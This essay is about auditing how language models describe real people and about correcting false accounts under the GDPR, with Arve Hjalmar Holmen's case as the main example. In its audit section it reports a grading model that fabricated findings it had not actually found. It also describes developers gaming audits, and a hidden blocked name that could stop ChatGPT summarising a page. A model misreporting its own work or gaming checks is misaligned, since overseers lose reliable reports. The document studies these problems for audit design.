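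OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The test measures whether the model's new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor. Checking for repeated errors is well suited to accounts of people, because it shows whether a known falsehood has come back. But the card has no separate result for questions about people. Removing identifying details may also remove the person's name, and auditors can't check an account of a person without it.

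### Testing relevance

An answer about a piano teacher can be factually accurate and still disclose a month they spent in a clinic. Privacy researchers have a method for checking for such disclosures. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes CIMemories, a test that uses invented people and labels every fact about them for every task. For a loan application, for example, it labels a person's income as necessary and their medical history as inappropriate.

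The same design works for convictions. An auditor writes a file about an invented woman who was convicted of embezzlement and now sings in a choir. One user asks whether the woman should look after a club's money, and another wants a programme note for a concert. The auditor uses the relevance test for convictions to label which facts belong in each answer. *Loose Lips* (2026) grades such answers with one model that detects which facts the text revealed and another that judges whether revealing them was appropriate. The grades yield completeness, the share of essential facts that the answer included, and leakage, the share of inappropriate facts that it included.

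Suppose the auditor writes 500 such files, and the model mentions the conviction in 460 of the 500 answers where it matters (92%) and 60 of the 500 where it doesn't (12%). The gap is 80 points. A model that always or never mentions convictions has a gap of zero. If the auditor published only the 12% figure, a model that never mentions convictions would score best, even though it would also omit the conviction when the club asks about its next treasurer.

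The irrelevant questions must include some where the fact about the person seems relevant. *PiSAs* (2026) tested AI agents that share information between several users, and found that they leaked inappropriate facts 53.0% of the time when the facts looked relevant to the task, but leaked clearly unrelated personal facts only 1.6% of the time. The concert programme is an easy case. A harder one would be a customer who asks whether D. built sound staircases, because an old fine for theft seems to bear on his character but is irrelevant to the quality of his carpentry. The auditor should repeat the test after each round of further training, since *Privacy Collapse* found that harmless-looking training can make a model worse at judging what to share.

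### Changing only the name

A model might mention a conviction more readily for some kinds of people than for others. An auditor can test for this by giving the model files that differ only in a name or a demographic detail. The files need to describe invented people, because changing a real person's name would either make the facts false or bring in facts about somebody else.

Economists have audited employers for bias by sending them identical résumés under different names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises studies that applied this method to language models. In one study with 42 prompt templates, the models' advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women. Another, with 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, found that models favoured white female-sounding names, so the direction of the bias depends on the task.

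*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) is more relevant to accounts of offenders. It measured how often 11 models flipped their decisions on invented cases after a change that should have made no difference. It also built 300 short criminal-justice cases from COMPAS, a set of real American records used to study predictions of reoffending, and changed the name or race in 200 of them. GPT-5.2, the only model tested on the COMPAS cases, flipped its decisions more often than the overall rate for the 11 models on invented cases. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. But if real records carry more social cues, tests on invented ones will understate the bias.

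In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran looked for such effects by comparing applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no reliable difference in any of the 36 they had planned in advance. Whether the model rated or ranked applications made about as much difference as race or gender, and wording and position also affected the verdicts. They warn that the result doesn't prove the model is fair, because the test could have missed smaller effects. Running several wordings of each prompt would help auditors check whether a difference comes from the name.

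A good audit also measures how much answers change when the demographic group stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency medicine, compared three changes: gender and name together, gender alone, and one name for another from the same group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If the same-group swap changes the result as much as the others do, the auditor has found noise. The study also left out cases where a swap would be medically implausible, just as an audit of biographies would leave out changing a Catholic priest's gender.

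Names are an imperfect signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found that its names conveyed social class as well as race, so any difference is a response to both. Familiarity is a related problem, which Wang and Song helped address by using control names that shared a first name or surname with a celebrity. Researchers also need to check that people read the names as intended. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used ChatGPT to produce 36 names for six groups and acknowledges that nobody tested this.

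These tests need large samples. If a model mentions an old conviction in 12% of programme notes about men and 8% of those about women, an auditor needs about 880 independent notes for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Auditing a Moving Target* made 5,400 calls for each run of a model, 25 for each of 216 versions of a start-up founder's profile.

### Tone and selection

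Bias in tone needs its own measure. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) had a model write essays about male and female biographies and used a classifier to count agentic sentences, which present the person as capable and in control. With a neutral prompt, 61.0% of sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women were agentic. With a gender-biased prompt, the figures were 63.1% and 28.8%. This model would have passed a test that used only neutral prompts, but real users' prompts will sometimes be biased.

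The choice of what to include is harder to score automatically. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) used psychologists' assessments and statistical measures to examine models' summaries of life-story interviews. The summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and were less likely to identify self-awareness as something Black men valued. They also gave emotionally important events too little space. Larger models weren't always better, and sometimes slanted the summaries more.

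To detect unfair weight, an auditor can measure how much of an account concerns an allegation and compare that share with what two or three experienced editors would allow. The account of the surgeon that dwells on her lawsuit would stand out. Editors will disagree about the right share, so the auditor should use their range instead of a single figure.

### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose an auditor checks *n* answers and finds no invented accusation. The true rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the answers are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

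$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor checks 300 answers and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures. If one of *n* answers fails, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor needs roughly 47,000 answers to rule out the same rate.

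Repeated answers about the same person aren't independent, because a model that has mistaken someone for a fraudster will probably repeat the mistake. In the extreme case, where all the answers about each person are alike, 30 answers about each of 1,000 people amount to only 1,000 independent results, and the auditor can't rule out an error rate below 3 in 1,000. Asking about more people is therefore better than asking more often about the same ones. Any limit the audit puts on the error rate also applies only to the groups in the sample, so 30,000 error-free answers about politicians don't show how accurate the model is about crime victims.

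### Correcting for the grader

Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check each biography. At that price, checking 30,000 answers would cost $120,000 for a single group, so auditors usually use another model to grade the answers and then need to correct its mistakes.

Suppose a grading model flags 3% of answers as faulty. On a set that people have already checked, it caught 90% of the true faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound answers. If *t* is the true rate of faults, then

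$$0.03=0.90\,t+0.02\,(1-t)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{0.03-0.02}{0.90-0.02}\approx 1.1\%$$

Of 10,000 answers, about 114 are faulty. The grader catches 102 of them but also flags 198 sound answers. Two out of three flags are therefore wrong, and an auditor who published the 3% flag rate as the error rate would report nearly three times the true figure.

The correction depends on knowing the grader's error rates precisely. If the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of sound answers instead of 2%, the true rate is 1.7%, and if it wrongly flags 2.5%, the true rate is 0.6%. Measuring this error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 sound answers that people have checked.

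For rare and serious faults, a grader works better as a filter. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a grader that misses a tenth of the faults, the auditor needs about 33,000 answers, compared with 30,000 if the grader missed none. If nearly all the answers are sound, the grader will flag around 670. People can read those for less than $3,000 and reject the false alarms.

A grader can also fail in ways that a fixed error rate doesn't capture. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted absurd statements in academic documents and asked a model to find them. The model invented plausible absurdities and reported those when it was given more documents than it could handle. An auditor should therefore give a grader one account at a time, require it to quote the sentence it objects to, and have ordinary software check that the sentence exists. Planting known faults among the answers throughout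 the audit shows whether the grader is still finding them.

### People with no record, and conversations nobody sees

Most private people have no reference record. A local newspaper may support four facts about someone, and a biography containing ten others could still be entirely true. Wikipedia has gaps too, though smaller ones. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's apparent errors, three were mistakes by the people checking, typically because the person's page left out a minor fact. Auditors should therefore separate claims that a source contradicts from claims they can't find anywhere. A claim they can't find, such as a mention of a hobby, may be harmless and true, but they should always count an untraceable accusation as a failure.

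Testing a model with real people's names creates its own privacy problem. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studied how AI agents can combine scattered public traces into a profile of one person. An auditor who submits ten thousand private names to a model with search could end up with ten thousand such profiles, some containing false accusations. Some testing by name is still necessary, because developers need to know what personal data a model has learned before they can remove any. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes this data as links between a person, a property and a value, such as D., occupation and joiner. Volunteers are the best people to test with, since they can consent and correct errors. When auditors must use other people's names, they should keep the grades but delete the model's responses.

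Volunteers' questions may not resemble what people ask in private. One way to study real use is to have users donate their conversations. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 206 reports from 26 students over two weeks, each with a transcript and the student's own view of how the conversation had gone. The researchers told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations, which was right, but this excluded many of the conversations in which someone asks about an ex-partner or a neighbour. The study also relied on students to judge success, and a student who gets a convincing false account of someone has no reason to report a failure.

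Developers can analyse far more conversations automatically than by having people read them. Anthropic's Clio has Claude summarise each conversation and check the summaries for private details. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models can overlook ambiguous names, which might include surnames that are also ordinary words. A system like Clio could therefore miss some accounts of people when counting them and leave names in its summaries.

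### How much access an outside auditor needs

Independent auditors often ask to see a model's internals, but developers resist to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much that access helps. They trained small networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see.

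More queries and computing power helped auditors measure unfairness between groups more than internal access did. Internal access mattered most for catching a developer that cheats, for instance by reporting the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. In tests on four language models, even a little internal access helped detect lies, but more access didn't always help with new kinds of lie. The fairness and cheating tests used small, simple classifiers, so their results are only a guide for a system like ChatGPT.

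If they do carry over, an auditor who wants to count invented crimes or run name swaps mainly needs permission to ask tens of thousands of questions of the same system the public uses, including its search. The auditor needs more access to check that the developer hasn't supplied a better-behaved version. Developers don't always grant much access, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation of a breach by OpenAI's agents, in which three researchers had six days at the company's offices and couldn't query the main model involved.

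In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance that indicate how far an audit relied on what the company chose to disclose. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An audit of accounts of people should therefore include the date, model version and settings used, and the auditor should repeat part of it after each update. The auditor should also keep some of the tested names secret. A developer that knows them all can add a filter for each, as Microsoft did for Martin Bernklau, and pass the next audit without improving its answers about anyone else.

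## Correcting an account after a complaint

A person whom a model falsely accuses of a crime still has to get the answer corrected, even if an audit shows that the model invents a crime in only one answer out of ten thousand. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025).

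The crimes were invented, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the answer was close to the real one. Those details may have come from training text or been lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The difference matters for correcting the account, because a developer can try to delete a fact its model has learned but can't delete a guess.

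### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR requires an organisation that controls personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to have data erased, with exceptions for freedom of expression and other interests. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request.

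These duties less obviously cover statements that a model makes up. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement looks like fact or fiction. This distinction is sensible, since nobody needs to correct a poem in which Holmen fights a dragon, but the answer about the murders looked like a news summary. That answer can't fall outside the law just because it was false, since the right to correct inaccurate data would then apply to nothing.

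The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, takes a similar view. According to its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), if developers expect a model to produce personal data, its output should comply with the accuracy principle. The Board adopted this version for public consultation in July 2026, so the wording may change. Its ChatGPT taskforce concluded in 2024 that warnings help users but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

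Regulators also disagree about whether hiding a false statement is enough. In an earlier case, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the company said it could block the date in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside the system as well as data that users see. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to what goes in and what comes out. On that view, a reliable filter would satisfy the law. It would not help with an open model, though, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

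### No ruling yet

Holmen's case has moved from Norway to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The noyb case file lists it as pending 20 months after the complaint, and its last entry is a June 2025 update from the Irish Data Protection Commission. The complaint about the date of birth, filed in Austria in April 2024, also went to Ireland and was still pending 19 months later, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

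No other decision settles the issue. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, mainly over the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that this was the only final GDPR penalty in Europe for ChatGPT's launch period, and that a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. The court ruled on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

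Regulators have gotten companies to change products without a final ruling. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and let people opt out of having their data used for training. But an individual may wait a long time for help. The Irish data protection authority received 45% more contacts in 2025 than in 2024. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) attributes the rise largely to people using AI to draft complaints.

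### Complaining to the developer

Writing to the developer is quicker. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites requests from anyone who thinks information about them is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date, whether or not they have an account. An authorised representative can also apply. OpenAI asks for proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats in which the information appeared. Someone who heard about a false answer from a colleague may have no link, so a developer should also accept a screenshot or the wording of the question.

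OpenAI weighs the person's public role, the age and sensitivity of the information, its effects on the person and the public interest in it. For convictions and allegations, it considers the outcome of the proceedings and how much time has passed since. Courts weigh largely the same factors when someone asks a search engine to delist a page.

The company judges accuracy from the evidence it receives and does not investigate disputed facts itself. Holmen could send a certificate showing that he has no criminal record, but hardly anyone can prove that they never harassed a colleague. The burden of proof should depend on where the claim came from. If a newspaper reported it, the complainant should explain what the newspaper got wrong. If nobody can find a source, the developer should remove the accusation without asking for proof of innocence, especially since the GDPR requires a controller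 to be able to demonstrate its compliance.

A person who complains won't necessarily find out what the model learned about them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person in the Netherlands who asked OpenAI for all the training data about them. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index of people. It could search for an identifier such as an email address, and its search for this person's found nothing, but such a search can't find every passage about someone. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training, but that would not stop a model from inventing something about them. The case took 19 months from the complaint to the regulator's record.

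### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted briber, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI removed the block on Mayer's name, saying that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

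A filter like this is quick to install and blocks the exact words reliably, whatever the model has learned. But it blocks a name, which many people may share. If 500 people are called David Mayer and one has complained, the filter also blocks answers about the other 499. A teacher with that name can't get help with his CV, and a student can't ask about the theatre historian David Mayer, who died in 2023. Someone could also hide a blocked name in a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

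The filter also protects the man poorly, because it removes true information about him along with the false, and it can miss a misspelling of his name or a question about "the father from Trondheim". A narrower filter would use his name, town and age to check whether a draft accuses him of murder. Even then, it would have to let through an accurate report such as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, which repeats the accusation to explain that it is false.

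### Search and the source page

noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for people. A developer can also attach a short verified note to a person's record in its search system, so that the model receives the correction whenever that person comes up. Neither measure changes the model, so it may repeat the claim when search is off or a question doesn't trigger it.

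If a false answer repeats a false web page, the best first step is to correct the page, because that helps everyone who uses it. The developer then has to refresh its stored copy and look for other sites that copied the error. Correcting the page could help someone whom a newspaper had confused with a defendant, although a model trained on the old page may still repeat the error. It can't help Holmen, since there was no page to correct.

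### Changing what the model has learned

Model editing changes a few parameters to replace one fact. ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, treats part of a layer as a lookup table. A matrix *W* turns a key *k*, the list of numbers that represents a name, into a value *v*, which carries facts about the person. To make the key *k\** produce a new value *v\**, ROME replaces the matrix with

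$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k\** gives exactly *v\**. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the effect on other names small. But two people with the same name may have almost the same key, so an edit meant for D. could change what the model produces about his namesake.

A fact edited out of a model may still be recoverable. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the editing method ROME to delete facts from GPT-J, an older open model, then tried to extract them by rephrasing questions and reading the model's intermediate layers. They recovered the deleted answer 38% of the time, counting an attempt as successful if the answer appeared on a short list of guesses.

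Unlearning tries to remove a whole set of training examples, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. A simple version adjusts the parameters to minimise

$$L_{\text{retain}}-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

where each *L* measures how badly the model predicts one set of texts. The model gets worse at predicting the texts it should forget while staying good at the rest, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Before any of this, a developer needs to know what the model has learned about the person. Staufer offers a test for this, called WikiMem, which checks whether a model gives the true value of a fact a higher probability than false alternatives across several wordings. It has so far covered only people in Wikidata and publicly available models, which leaves out most private people and ChatGPT.

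Methods for making models forget have done poorly in tests. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, and then tried to make them forget some of the authors. None of the methods tested produced a model like one that had never seen those authors. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, warn that existing tests can miss damage to unrelated knowledge, as well as facts that resurface when questions are paraphrased or indirect. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that recovery is a particular problem when the target is a whole entity, such as a person, because many other facts connect to it. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a model can often infer a removed fact from related ones. For example, a model trained to forget D.'s fine might still reconstruct it from facts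 about the shop he stole from and the court's list of cases.

Forgotten facts can also return when a developer updates the model. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, which restored 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the others. The new data needn't contain any forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless text can bring the content back, and attributed this mainly to sentences with a similar structure (explained in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, 2026). A routine update with a batch of obituaries might therefore revive an old claim about someone who isn't in any of them.

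Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory, and even this can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models which retained 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning had 83% of it after rounding, probably because unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding cancelled the changes. Their tests used news and books rather than biographies, so the figures are only a guide.

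Retraining from scratch without the relevant text is the most thorough way to remove a learned fact, but nobody will retrain a large model for one complaint. The EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. For sensitive data such as health information, it recommends blocking the output immediately and considering unlearning in the longer term. Retraining wouldn't guarantee a fix for Holmen, because a model with less text about him might guess again. A later model may also learn from news reports that put his name beside the word "murder".

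### Checking the repair

A developer should first repeat the question that produced the false answer, then paraphrase it and ask it in other languages, as an auditor would. Even if the false claim doesn't appear in 300 answers, its true rate could be nearly 1%. If users ask 10,000 questions a week about someone, that could mean almost 100 false answers a week. The developer should also ask about namesakes and about true facts from the complainant's life, to check that the repair hasn't erased them.

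The developer should then add the tests to a permanent set that it runs before every release, because a false claim can come back in different words, as Keene alleges happened to him. The developer should also give the complainant the date, the model version, a summary of the tests, and a way to reopen the case without starting again.

### Newspapers and Wikipedia

Press and encyclopedia procedures leave a more visible record of corrections. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) regulates most of Britain's national newspapers and enforces the Editors' Code.

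| Publisher | Who may ask for a correction | What readers can see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper under IPSO | The person affected, or others if the inaccuracy is significant | A correction, published promptly and with due prominence |
| Wikipedia | Anyone | The new text, and usually the old version and the discussion |
| ChatGPT | The subject or an authorised representative | New answers without the claim, though old chats may keep it |

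noyb pointed out that Holmen's original conversation was still there after ChatGPT's answers had changed. A newspaper can't find everyone who read yesterday's edition, but a developer that stores chats could add a correction to the ones containing the false claim. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires a controller to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An automated search through private chats has its own privacy cost, so it should look only for the specific claim, and nobody should read the results. For a false accusation of murder, that cost seems worth paying.

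### When the subject is dead

OpenAI's removal page doesn't mention the dead. Under the GDPR, D.'s daughter and his namesake can complain only about data about themselves. An executor handles D.'s estate but in most countries has no general power over what people write about him. If a model calls D. a fraudster and mentions no living person, there may be no one with a legal right to have it corrected.

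For dead people, developers could follow Wikipedia and accept corrections from anyone who has evidence. The daughter might send a death notice showing that D. died in 2024, before a fraud trial that the model attributes to him. A historian could point to a misread letter, and an archive could report that a file belongs to another man. Developers should decide on the evidence, because a stranger can be right about a man when his daughter is wrong. They would need to know who is asking mainly when relatives want painful details left out, such as the manner of a recent death.

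Requests to remove true facts need stricter treatment, or descendants could have embarrassing facts taken out of the record. If a colonial governor's grandson asks a developer to omit a massacre, the developer should refuse, however distressed the grandson is, because the massacre was a public act and other families lost people in it. If D.'s daughter asks the developer to omit the 1989 fine, it can apply the same relevance test it would apply without her request.

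Each omission granted to a family should expire after a few years unless someone renews it, since the reason for it usually weakens as the people it protects die. Developers should also publish how many such requests they receive and grant, and let historians and archives challenge decisions. Publishing the names would expose the private families the omissions are meant to protect, but an independent reviewer could see the full list and check that it doesn't include public officials such as governors.
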